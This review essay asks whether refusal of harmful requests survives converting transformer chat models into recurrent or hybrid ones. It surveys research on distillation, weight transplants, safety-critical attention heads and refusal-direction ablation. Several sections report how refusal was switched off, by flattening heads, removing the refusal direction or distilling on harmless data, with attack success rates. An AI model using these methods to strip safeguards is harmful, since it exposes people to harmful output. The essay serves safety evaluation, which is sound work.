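# Whether instruction-following and safety behaviors survive conversion to recurrent architectures

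## Background: converting a chat model to a recurrent one

Most large language models are transformers. Their attention layers let each token (a word or a piece of one) use information from all the tokens before it, but they need memory that grows with the length of the text. Recurrent layers do a similar job with a fixed amount of memory. Conversion means replacing some or all of a pretrained transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers, then training the converted model (the student) to recover the behavior of the original (the teacher).

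A developer might convert a chat model to a recurrent architecture to save memory and find that its benchmark scores remain similar. Those scores may not show whether the converted model still follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, as the original was trained to do.

In *Llamba*, Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025) converted Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a model without attention layers. They used 12 billion training tokens, under 0.1% of what Meta had used for the original. The converted model's scores on eight standard tests average 67.8 (the paper prints 68.8), against 69.4 for the original. Seven of the tests are multiple-choice, and the eighth asks for the last word of a passage. None of them measures refusal, so a converted model could stop refusing requests entirely and still keep the same average.

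Conversion is also cheap. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of converting a 72-billion-parameter model at under $2,000. At that price, groups other than the one that did the model's safety training can afford to convert it, and they may have neither the original safety data nor the original tests.

### Attention and its growing cache

For each token t, an attention layer computes three vectors by multiplying the token's current representation with three learned matrices. These are the query q_t, the key k_t and the value v_t. The layer scores the query against the key of every token so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

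o_t = Σ_(i≤t) w_(t,i) v_i, with w_(t,i) = softmax over i of (q_t · k_i / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. A fourth learned matrix, the output projection, passes the result on to the rest of the network.

To generate each token, an attention layer needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the software stores them in a key-value cache that grows with every token. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia-1B, a small open transformer, with a fully recurrent student made from it. For a single sequence, Pythia-1B's cache took 128 MiB at about 1,000 tokens and 2,048 MiB at about 16,000, while the student's took 32 MiB at both lengths. The difference in speed also depended on length. With the best batch size for each model, the student generated text at 0.66 times Pythia-1B's rate at 1,000 tokens and 8.5 times its rate at 16,000.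 Developers therefore have most reason to convert a model that will handle long documents or conversations.

### From attention to a recurrent layer

A recurrent layer keeps a state h, an array of numbers whose size never changes, and updates it once per token:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t,  y_t = C_t h_t

The term B_t x_t writes the new token into the state, and C_t reads the output y_t from the state. A_t controls how much of the old state remains. In Mamba-2, a widely used recurrent design, A_t simply multiplies the state by a single number. If that number were 0.99 at every step, a token's contribution would shrink to about 37% of its original size after 100 more tokens. Usually the number depends on the input, so the layer can keep some stretches of text and drop others.

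The two kinds of layer look unrelated, but removing the softmax (and the scaling by √d, which is a constant) brings them together. The attention output then becomes Σ_(i≤t) (q_t · k_i) v_i. Since the query is the same in every term, it can move outside the sum. What stays inside is a sum of products of keys and values, which does not involve the query, and the layer can keep it as a running total:

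h_t = h_(t-1) + k_t v_t

This is the recurrent update with A_t set to one, a special case known as linear attention. It gives a direct correspondence between the parts of an attention layer and those of a recurrent one, which Wang, Paliotta and colleagues (2024), in *The Mamba in the Llama*, used to carry the teacher's weights over:

| Attention layer (teacher) | Recurrent layer (student) | Role in the student |
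|---|---|---|
| value v_t | x_t | the content that enters the state |
| key k_t | B_t | where in the state it goes |
| query q_t | C_t | what the layer reads out |
| output projection | output projection | passes the result on |
| no counterpart | A_t and a step size Δ_t | decay of older content |

The copied matrices matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues tested a student that kept half its attention layers. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.09 with the copied matrices and 7.4 with random ones.

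The student does not begin as a working copy of the teacher. Softmax can put nearly all the weight on one earlier token, and simple forms of linear attention tend to lose this sharpness. The teacher also has no equivalent of the decay parameters, so developers initialize them in different ways. Moudgil and colleagues begin with no decay, so that the new layer starts out as linear attention, while *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) describes a recipe that sets the gating parameters at random. According to *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026), copying only the attention matrices often gives the student such a poor start that much of the later training goes into repairing it.

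In *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training fits each new layer to the output of the attention layer it replaces. After this stage, the student model writes coherent text that is inaccurate and unrelated to the prompt. How the final model responds to harmful requests therefore depends partly on the training that follows.

The rest of the network changes less. Each transformer block also contains an MLP layer, a feed-forward network that processes every token separately, and conversion usually copies these layers whole. In *Transformers to SSMs*, Bick, Li and colleagues (2024) also copied the token embeddings, the normalization layers and the output head, which turns the last layer's result into next-token probabilities. Training can still change the copied weights. Wang and colleagues froze the MLP layers only during the first stage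 of training. To make Llamba, Bick and colleagues trained them throughout the final stage at the same rate as the new layers.

Many student models are hybrids, which keep some of the original attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent ones. A model's attention share is the percentage of the original attention layers it keeps. Raje and colleagues kept 9 of 36, a share of 25%. Llamba and the RADLADS models have a share of 0%.

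### Post-training

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text from the web and other large collections. The resulting base model often answers a question with more questions. Post-training, which has three main parts, then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to give those responses a high probability. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), a model learns at this stage to reason, follow instructions, format its responses and use the chat template, which is the set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

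Preference training then uses comparisons. For one prompt x there are two responses, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. One approach is to train a separate reward model on such comparisons and then apply reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and minimizes a loss on the pairs themselves:

loss = −log σ( β log [p(y_w|x) / p_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [p(y_l|x) / p_ref(y_l|x)] )

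Here p is a response's probability under the model being trained, and p_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy saved just after supervised fine-tuning. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls as p/p_ref for the preferred response rises relative to p/p_ref for the rejected one.

Safety training mostly applies these same methods to different data. The prompts include harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless requests that look similar, which it should answer normally. Refusal is therefore a learned pattern in the same weights as everything else, with no separate module that a developer could check for after conversion.

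The order and number of training stages vary between developers. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, then distillation from a teacher, then reinforcement learning that includes human feedback.

### Distillation and KL divergence

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs or its probabilities for the next token. The simpler method is to train the student on the teacher's responses as if they were correct answers. Training on the probabilities gives the student more information per token, and the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over possible next tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

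In an invented example, a user asks for help with a poisoning. The teacher gives 95% probability to a token that opens a refusal and 5% to one that opens a compliant answer, while the student gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40), or about 0.33. Training to reduce it would move the student back toward refusing, provided that the training text contains prompts like this one or close enough to it.

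Raje and colleagues use two versions of the measure. They compute forward KL, the version just described, on a fixed collection of text. Reverse KL swaps the roles of teacher and student, so tokens are weighted by the student's probabilities. In the example it is about 0.56, because the student gives a high probability to an opening that the teacher gives a low probability. They compute reverse KL on text that the student generates, which is called on-policy distillation.

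### Measures of safety

Three measures recur in safety testing.

- Refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. If it declines 90 of 100 requests for working malware, the rate is 90%.
- Attack success rate is the share of harmful or adversarial prompts that obtain the unwanted output, so lower is safer. If 15 of 100 prompts that dress up a bomb recipe as a film script produce the recipe, the rate is 15%.
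- Over-refusal is declining a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

Relying on any one of these measures is risky for converted models. A badly damaged student may answer a harmful request with repetitive or irrelevant text, which gives it both a low refusal rate and a low attack success rate. Raje and colleagues show that students can collapse in this way over long generations. The apparent safety of such a student would disappear once further training repaired its fluency. A student that refuses nearly everything would also score well on both measures, and only a test of over-refusal would reveal the problem.

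### Three cases of conversion

Whether one can say that refusal survived conversion depends on which model the developer started with and what training followed. The literature contains three cases that are easy to confuse.

A developer may convert a base model and post-train it afterwards. Bick, Li and colleagues converted Phi-1.5, and Moudgil and colleagues converted Pythia-1B. Both are base models, and neither group post-trained the result. If someone post-trained one of these students and it then refused harmful requests, that would be good evidence that a recurrent model can learn to refuse, but no evidence that refusal passes from teacher to student, since the teacher had no safety training.

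A developer may instead convert a chat model and then repeat the post-training. Wang and colleagues did this with Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They distilled each teacher into a student using responses the teacher had written, then applied supervised fine-tuning on public instruction data, followed by DPO. If such a student refuses a harmful request, it may have kept the refusal from the teacher or learned it again from the new data. Testing after each stage could separate these two explanations, but testing only the finished model cannot. They are even harder to separate here because Wang and colleagues used the teacher as the reference model in DPO, so even the preference training ties the student to the teacher's probabilities.

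The remaining possibility is to convert a chat model and train the student only to imitate the teacher. Here "survive" has its plain meaning, because if the student refuses fewer of the same harmful prompts than the teacher, the loss happened in conversion. Raje and colleagues took this approach and state that they used neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning. Goldstein and colleagues also took it when they converted Qwen2.5 chat models. Llamba is a less clear case because the last part of its distillation used a much larger teacher, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the student may have learned refusals from it that the original model never made.

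The papers' labels don't always show which case applies. Raje and colleagues write that RADLADS used supervised fine-tuning as post-training, but the fine-tuning that Goldstein and colleagues describe is training on longer stretches of web text, which includes nothing meant to teach refusal. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, likewise converted the Qwen3 models using only educational web pages. In their limitations section, they write that instruction-following and alignment behaviors "may be diminished by our conversion process", and they call this a common shortcoming of all existing methods for distilling into hybrid models. This is a warning rather than a measurement, since their tests mainly cover common-sense reasoning and the recall of facts from long texts.

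## Where refusal sits in the network, and what conversion replaces

One reason to expect refusal to survive conversion is that the student's MLP layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, are usually copied from the teacher. If safety training stores refusal mainly in those layers, the student starts with it, and later training only has to avoid damaging it.

Experiments support the claim about storage fairly well. The conclusion about survival is less certain, because an MLP layer can act only on the information that reaches it, and attention layers deliver much of that information in a transformer.

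### Moving safety-trained weights into unaligned models

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for refusal by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a model of the same architecture without safety training, then counting how many harmful requests the mixed model refused. They copied either the weights of every MLP layer (an MLP transplant) or the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention layer (an attention transplant).

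They did this for two pairs of models. The first pair was RealSafe-R1-7B, which had received safety training on about 15,000 examples, and its unaligned counterpart, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The second pair was saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned Llama model, and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the number of refusals on three sets of 30 harmful prompts.

| Prompt set | RealSafe, MLP | RealSafe, attention | saferlhf, MLP | saferlhf, attention |
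|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| SGXSTest | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

The MLP transplant restored more refusals than the attention transplant in all six comparisons, by a factor of at least 2.7. Thirty prompts is a small sample, so Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the RealSafe pair with 100 new harmful prompts. The MLP transplant produced 61 refusals and the attention transplant produced 8.

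These counts differ from ordinary refusal rates because Zong and colleagues kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the unaligned model answered. A score of 0 means that the mixed model behaves like the unaligned one, and a score of 30 that it behaves like the safety-trained one. Selecting prompts this way sharpens the contrast, but the counts don't measure how the mixed models would respond to an ordinary sample of harmful requests. The second pair is also harder to interpret because Zong and colleagues describe saferlhf_ultra_sft as a fine-tuned version of the instruct variant of Llama-3.1-8B, but name the recipient only as Llama-3.1-8B. If the recipient was the base model, the transplant carried over Meta's instruction training as well as the later safety training.

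Transplanting the MLP weights also transferred over-refusal. In the larger test, the MLP transplant wrongly refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, against 2 for the attention transplant. The harmless prompts also came from cases where the two original models disagreed, so the MLP transplant restored about a third of the safety-trained model's mistakes, along with about three-fifths of its correct refusals. This doesn't mean that the mixed model would refuse a third of ordinary requests. In the saferlhf pair, the MLP transplant wrongly refused none of 5 harmless TwinPrompt requests and 3 of 18 from SGXSTest, but these samples are too small to support much of a conclusion.

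Zong and colleagues also divided the MLP layers into groups of four. In the larger test, the most effective single group, layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero), restored only 13 of the 100 refusals. Six of the seven groups together restored 64, and all seven restored 61. Refusal in this model seems to depend on many MLP layers working together, with some concentration in the middle of the network.

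Even the full MLP transplant refused far less often than the original safety-trained model, which had refused all 100 prompts when Zong and colleagues selected them. The two transplants produced 69 refusals in total, so at least 31 prompts were refused by neither mixed model. Refusing some of these prompts may require the safety-trained attention and MLP weights together. Other refusals may depend on smaller components that neither transplant moved, or on chance, since the models sampled their answers. MLP weights therefore account for most of the refusal that can be moved with a single kind of weight, but the experiment doesn't show that they account for refusal by themselves.

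### Why copied MLP layers may not be enough

Every mixed model in this study had working attention layers. An MLP transplant left the recipient with its own attention weights, and those came from a fully trained transformer of the same design. Conversion takes the attention mechanism away and puts a different one in its place. The difference matters because of how the layers connect. Leaving out normalization, a transformer block computes

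a_l = x_l + Attention_l(x_l)

x_(l+1) = a_l + MLP_l(a_l)

Here x_l is the input to block l. Each layer reads from the residual stream, the running sum passed from block to block, and adds its own output to it. The MLP layer's input a_l therefore contains the output of the attention layer just before it and, through x_l, the outputs of all earlier layers. If a recurrent layer replaces the attention layer and its output differs by an error e_l, the MLP layer receives a_l + e_l instead of a_l. The error stays in the stream, and later blocks add their own errors to it.

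An MLP layer processes each token separately, so it can't retrieve missing information from earlier in the prompt. Suppose a user asks which household chemicals produce a poisonous gas. The model predicts the first token of its response at the last position of the prompt, where the MLP layers have access to the word "poisonous" only through what the attention layers have brought forward.

Refusal could fail even if the MLP weights are copied exactly. Suppose one MLP unit pushes the response toward refusal whenever its input exceeds 1.0, and a harmful request produces an input of 1.2 in the teacher. If the student's recurrent layers deliver only 70% of that signal, the input is 0.84, so the unit stays inactive and the student doesn't refuse.

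Raje and colleagues' student produced off-topic text after its first training stage. This fits this picture, since one would expect such text if much of the network still worked but the content of the prompt no longer reached it properly. Later training reduces such errors, at least on text like the training text, though it can also change the copied MLP weights. The transplants cannot show how far conversion shifts the inputs to the MLP layers on harmful prompts in particular.

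If a conversion recipe also reuses the attention matrices, it keeps any changes that safety training made to them. But the recurrent layer uses these matrices in a different calculation, so the changes may not have the same effect.

### Attention heads that refusal depends on

Other research finds that refusal relies heavily on a few parts of the attention layers, which at first seems to contradict the transplant study. An attention layer consists of several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama-2-7b-chat, an old model with 1,024 heads, by disabling one head at a time and using KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed on a harmful prompt. Most heads made almost no difference. Disabling the most influential head for each prompt raised the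 average attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7b, which has the same base model, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

The attack success rate depended on how the head was disabled. Zhou and colleagues either flattened the head's attention, so that it gave equal weight to every token so far, or left its attention pattern alone and shrank its output to almost nothing. For heads chosen over a whole set of harmful prompts, flattening raised the attack success rate by 0.68 on one set and 0.63 on another, averaged over groups of one to five heads. Shrinking the output raised it by 0.02 and 0.00. The gap was smaller for heads chosen separately for each prompt, where flattening added 0.46 and 0.50 and shrinking added 0.22 and 0.30.

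*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) tested newer models, removing the output of up to 20 safety-related heads at once from a Mistral, a LLaMA-3 and a Gemma model. At most one refusal changed in each. This is evidence against the idea that a handful of heads produce refusal. It is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found when they shrank the output of heads chosen over a whole prompt set, although the two groups picked the heads differently.

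One possible explanation is that the rest of the network can compensate for a head with no output, while a flattened head still adds the wrong output to the residual stream. If so, conversion has more in common with flattening than with removing a head's output, because a recurrent layer writes an approximation of what the attention layer would have written, often with less of softmax's sharpness. The comparison is limited, since developers train the recurrent layers to match the originals, whereas Zhou and colleagues did not let their models adapt.

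Zhou and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the MLP transplant. They replaced only the attention weights of a safety-trained model with those of the base model, and the result was almost as safe as the original. They also found that Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b share many of their safety heads, and concluded that these heads get their role mainly from pretraining.

The two results mostly don't conflict, because the experiments measure different things. Transplanting weights between a safety-trained and an unaligned model shows which of the changes made by safety training matter for refusal, and those are mostly in the MLP weights. Disabling attention heads shows which ones the running model needs in order to refuse, including heads that already worked the same way before safety training. The transplant study only swapped working attention weights for other working attention weights,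 whereas conversion replaces attention with a different mechanism. Refusal can therefore fail after conversion if the replacement responds differently, even if safety training mostly changed the MLPs.

It therefore matters which attention layers the developer keeps in a hybrid model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also found safety concentrated in a small subset of heads, and proposed a training method that spreads it over more of them. The method was meant as a defense against jailbreaks, but it might also help safety behavior survive conversion. A hybrid that keeps a quarter of the attention layers could easily lose all the critical heads if there are only a few, but would be less likely to if there are many.

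There is no obvious rule for choosing the layers, though. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers and confirmed, by intervening on them, that they support refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studied reasoning models and identified a small share of heads that work against refusal. Replacing those heads could make a student refuse more often than its teacher. These studies give good reason to expect that conversion can change refusal, but they don't establish in which direction or by how much.

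### The refusal direction

Whether a recurrent layer can take over attention's part in refusal is easier to study through activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes a prompt. At any one point in the network, the activations for a token form a long list of numbers, or a vector. One can record these vectors for many harmful and many harmless prompts, average each group, and subtract:

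u = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The result u is a unit vector pointing from the average harmless prompt toward the average harmful one. It is called the refusal direction if changing the activations along it changes whether the model refuses. According to Zong and colleagues, Arditi and others found in 2024 that removing this one direction suppressed refusal in each transformer they studied, and that adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Wollschläger and others argued in 2025 that several directions are involved, so u is best treated as one important direction among a few.

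The intervention makes this a causal test. A classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts by their activations shows only that the activations contain that information. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that safety features in the middle layers stay substantially active even when an attack gets past refusal. A model can evidently represent a request as harmful and still answer it. A converted model could fail in the same way, and the classifier would still separate the prompts even though the refusal rate had fallen.

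### From Llama to Falcon-Mamba

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) asked whether recurrent models represent refusal in the same way as transformers. Their main recurrent model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers. They also tested RWKV-6, which uses another recurrent design, and Zamba2-7B, a hybrid.

Two models can't share a refusal direction in the literal sense, because each has its own internal coordinates. Suppose that activations consisted of only two numbers, and that the step from harmless to harmful were (2, 0) in one model and (0, 2) in another. The directions look unrelated, yet a quarter turn carries one exactly onto the other. Bosco and Srinivasan looked for a turn of this kind in 4,096 dimensions. They gave the same prompts to Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba, collected the paired activations X_s (source) and X_t (target),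 and solved

R = argmin ‖R X_s − X_t‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The constraint allows R to rotate or reflect the activations but not to stretch them. A more flexible map could have fit Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction from almost any starting point, producing an apparent match. The match is a little less strict than "rotation" suggests, because Bosco and Srinivasan first rescaled each dimension to a common spread.

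They checked the map in two ways before any intervention. First, a classifier trained to detect harmful prompts in Llama's activations worked just as well on Falcon-Mamba's after the rotation, with an AUROC of 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the AUROC fell to 0.33. Second, they left out one category of harm at a time. On discrimination, the hardest category, Falcon-Mamba's own classifier reached 0.78 and the one carried over from Llama reached 0.75. Both classifiers did well on the same categories and worst on discrimination, which suggests that the two models represent harm in related ways.

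For the causal test, Bosco and Srinivasan mapped the refusal direction into the target model, removed it from the model's activations, and checked whether the model answered more harmful prompts. As a control, they removed a random direction that they had passed through the same map and made perpendicular to the target's own refusal direction. The table gives attack success rates, as scored by an automated judge.

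| Target model and location | Source | No intervention | Carried-over direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6 | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, recurrent layers | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The evidence is strong for Falcon-Mamba. Removing the refusal direction taken from Llama had about the same effect on the model as removing its own, which gave 41.5%, while removing a random direction had no effect. All the outputs remained coherent, so the model was complying rather than breaking down.

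The RWKV-6 result is weaker because removing a random direction also led the model to answer almost a third of the harmful prompts, though removing the carried-over direction had a clearly larger effect. Refusal in this model seems fragile under many kinds of disturbance. This could matter for conversion, which also disturbs a network in ways not specific to refusal, but the evidence comes from only one model, and nobody has matched the size of the disturbance to a real conversion error.

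Refusal is easy to mismeasure. After the intervention, RWKV-6 often apologized and then complied, so a simple check for refusal phrases near the start of the response gave attack success rates of 28.3% for the carried-over direction and 0.7% for the random one. These are far below the figures from the judge, which scores the whole response. Two human raters largely agreed with the judge on Falcon-Mamba, but they rated only a few responses from RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

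In Zamba2, intervening at the recurrent layers had a very large effect, though some outputs lost coherence. A weaker intervention there left every output coherent and still gave a rate of 60.0%, against 5.0% for the random direction. At the attention layers the rate rose only from 8.9% to 16.7%, and the confidence interval overlaps with the control's. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the difference arises because Zamba2 has 68 recurrent layers and attention at only 13 points, but they did not test this. Strengthening the model's own refusal direction at the attention layers did prove an effective defense, but keeping a few attention layers in a hybrid does not guarantee that refusal will depend mainly on them.

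### What this implies for a converted model

Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention layers, represents harmful requests much as Llama does and can use that representation to refuse, so losing attention in conversion need not prevent refusal. Some of the parts that conversion has to create from scratch may also matter less than feared. The step size Δ_t, which has no counterpart in attention, carries a clear signal of harm in Falcon-Mamba. Yet when Bosco and Srinivasan fixed it at a constant value, the refusal rate changed only from 91.7% to 95.8% over 24 responses. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the signal also reaches the layer's output by other routes.

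These findings do not show that conversion preserves refusal, because Bosco and Srinivasan did not compare a teacher with a student made from it. If developers trained Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2 as recurrent or hybrid models from the start, each learned to refuse through its own training, and the similarity to Llama means that different architectures arrive at similar representations. Even if one of them began as a transformer, the study did not measure that transformer's refusals for comparison.

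Another of their results shows why a shared representation of harm is not enough to preserve refusal. Codestral-Mamba-7B, a recurrent model for writing code, has had only light safety training. Its activations separate harmful from harmless prompts perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but it seldom refuses, and strengthening the refusal direction did not change that. If a student inherited its teacher's representation of harm but lost the link to refusal, its activations would look much the same.

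The method could be adapted to test conversion directly, and the test should be simpler than the original. Separately trained models have such different coordinates that Llama's refusal direction, without the rotation, is almost perpendicular to the target's own (a cosine of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction). A student probably starts out in its teacher's coordinates, because the parts it inherits read from or write to the residual stream. A researcher could therefore try removing the teacher's refusal direction from the student without rotating it first. If this had the same effect as in the teacher, and removing a random direction did not, that would be good evidence that the student had inherited the mechanism rather than learned a new one.

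A researcher running such a test would have to choose carefully where to read the direction. Bosco and Srinivasan got usable results when they estimated it from what a single layer adds to the residual stream, but mostly incoherent text when they estimated it from the accumulated sum and then strengthened it. In a transformer, the researcher can use the output of either an attention layer or an MLP layer. Conversion replaces the attention outputs, so a developer who monitors a chat model using a direction estimated from those outputs would have to estimate it again for the student. Since a student can keep the direction and still refuse less often, the researcher would also have to give both models the same harmful prompts and count the refusals.

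## What the student learns from distillation

Copied weights can give a student much of what it needs to refuse harmful requests, but the new recurrent layers have to learn from the distillation data what information to pass on. If those data contain few harmful requests, the student may imitate its teacher well in ordinary conversation but refuse harmful requests less often than the teacher does.

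Most of the evidence on this point comes from ordinary distillation, in which the student keeps its attention layers. These experiments show what the training text alone does to refusal, but not how much a change of architecture adds to that effect.

### A recipe in three stages

In August 2024, Wang and colleagues published an early and detailed recipe for converting chat models. They assumed that most of a transformer's knowledge stays in its copied MLP layers, so they used no pretraining text and focused on recovering the teacher's fine-tuning and alignment.

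In the first stage, the teacher writes answers to prompts from UltraChat and UltraFeedback, two public datasets. The student trains on these answers for one pass through the data, with the loss

loss = Σ_t [ −α log p_S(ŷ_t) + β KL(p_T ‖ p_S) ]

Here ŷ_t is the token the teacher generated at position t, and p_S and p_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at that position, given the prompt and the answer so far. The first term trains the student on the teacher's answers, and the second trains it on the teacher's probabilities. Wang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.1.

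The teacher's probabilities can still matter a lot even though β is low. If the teacher samples its answers from those probabilities, the first term equals, on average, the KL divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the student, so both terms train the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on three public instruction datasets: GenQA, InfinityInstruct and OpenHermes 2.5. The student now learns from the answers in these datasets instead of its teacher's. In the third stage, DPO, students of Zephyr train on preference pairs from UltraFeedback, which Zephyr's developers had also used, and students of Llama-3 train on a mixture of public preference data.

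Freezing the MLP layers during the first stage greatly lowered the student's perplexity. A student with half its attention layers reached a perplexity of 2.09 with frozen MLP layers and 9.1 without. For a student with no attention layers, the figures were 3.36 and 66.7. A likely reason is that the new recurrent layers at first send poor inputs to the MLP layers, and without freezing, training would change the copied MLP weights to suit those inputs.

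All weights, including the MLP weights, change from the second stage on. Inherited refusals are probably most at risk then, because MLP weights accounted for most of the refusal that Zong and colleagues could move from one model to another. Whether the refusals survive depends on what the student learns about harmful requests from the instruction data.

Wang and colleagues later simplified the recipe for newer models. They made students from smaller Llama models, trained them on GenQA and InfinityInstruct with Llama-3.1-70B as the teacher, and froze no layers. As with Llamba, some of these students' refusals may therefore come from the larger teacher.

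### What the data would have to contain

The recipe produces hybrids that do well on chat tests, but it was not designed around refusal. Wang and colleagues name their training datasets but don't say how many prompts are harmful, how many answers are refusals, or whether anyone filtered out refusals.

These details could change the outcome in either direction. A dataset without harmful prompts gives the student no direct training in refusing. If the dataset has harmful prompts but its makers removed the refusals as unhelpful, the remaining answers teach the student to comply. The first stage is safer in this respect because the teacher writes the answers and will refuse where it normally would, but this helps only if some prompts call for a refusal.

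The teacher's safety training matters just as much. Wang and colleagues list Zephyr as aligned with DPO and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as aligned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. These labels don't show how often either model refuses, because preference training teaches whatever the preferred answers have in common. If the pairs reward detailed and helpful answers, a model can go through DPO and still comply with many harmful requests. A student of such a teacher might also comply with them, but it would have learned this from the teacher rather than lost a safety behavior in conversion.

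Before training, a developer can easily measure the teacher's refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts and use a classifier to count the refusals in the training answers. Without these two numbers, a low refusal rate in the finished student is hard to interpret.

### How an average hides lost refusals

Even when the data do contain refusals, they may have little weight in the total loss. Consider an invented example in which the teacher begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal with probability 0.95, and the student does so with probability 0.50. Treating all other openings as a single alternative, the KL divergence at this token is

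0.95 × ln(0.95/0.50) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.50) ≈ 0.49

The divergence is in nats (it uses natural logarithms) and is large for a single token. If the opening of an answer decides the rest, the student refuses only about half of the requests that its teacher would almost always refuse.

Suppose 1% of the training prompts are harmful, every answer is 200 tokens long, and the student and teacher agree everywhere else. In 100 answers, only one of the 20,000 tokens has the divergence of 0.49, so the average is about 0.000025 nats per token.

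Perplexity gives a sense of scale because its logarithm is also an average per token. Wang and colleagues report a perplexity of 2.02 for Zephyr and 2.09 for the hybrid with half the attention layers, a gap of about 0.034 nats. The lost refusals in the example would account for less than a thousandth of that gap. They would raise a perplexity of 2.02 to about 2.02005, a change too small for anyone to notice.

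The example is deliberately extreme because it puts the whole disagreement on one token. If the student diverged from the teacher by 0.49 nats on all 200 tokens of each refusal, the average would be about 0.005 nats, roughly a seventh of the gap. A developer might then see an effect but could not tell that it came from refusals.

The calculation shows that a low average loss or a good perplexity is not evidence that refusals are intact. This would change little if 10% of the prompts were harmful, since the lost refusals would still make up less than 1% of the gap. Training might still restore refusal, because the loss on each harmful prompt is high. Even at a 1% share, a dataset of 100,000 prompts would contain 1,000 harmful ones, which may be enough to teach the behavior.

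### Distillation on harmless data

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured the effect of distilling with only harmless requests. In each of three model families, they distilled a larger instruction-tuned model into a smaller one. The students were Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. All three kept their original architecture and had learned to refuse before the experiment began.

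Budathoki and colleagues trained their students on about 11,400 general instructions from the public Dolly dataset. Half the loss came from the dataset's reference answers and half from forward KL to the teacher. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. They presented the training data either in the model's chat template or in a plain format without its special markers, but tested every student with the chat template.

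The table gives attack success rates in percent on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

| Student and test | Before distillation | After, plain format | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.18 | 29.81 | 39.75 |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 27.36 | 30.86 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.56 | 14.25 | 19.56 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 19.18 | 51.36 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.69 | 17.81 | 30.81 |
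| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 34.93 | 40.99 |

With the chat template, every student became less safe on both SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. The size of the loss varied widely, and which test showed the larger loss depended on the model family. Gemma's rate of unsafe responses rose by 35 points on SORRY-Bench but only 8 on HarmBench, whereas Llama's rose by 4 points on SORRY-Bench and 28 on HarmBench. A developer who ran only one test could easily have missed most of the loss.

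The teachers' refusals did not protect the students, which makes sense because a teacher has no reason to refuse a harmless request. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with the chat template but no teacher, did about as much harm as distillation to Gemma on SORRY-Bench (53.18%) and Qwen on HarmBench (31.94%), but less to Llama on HarmBench (22.50%).

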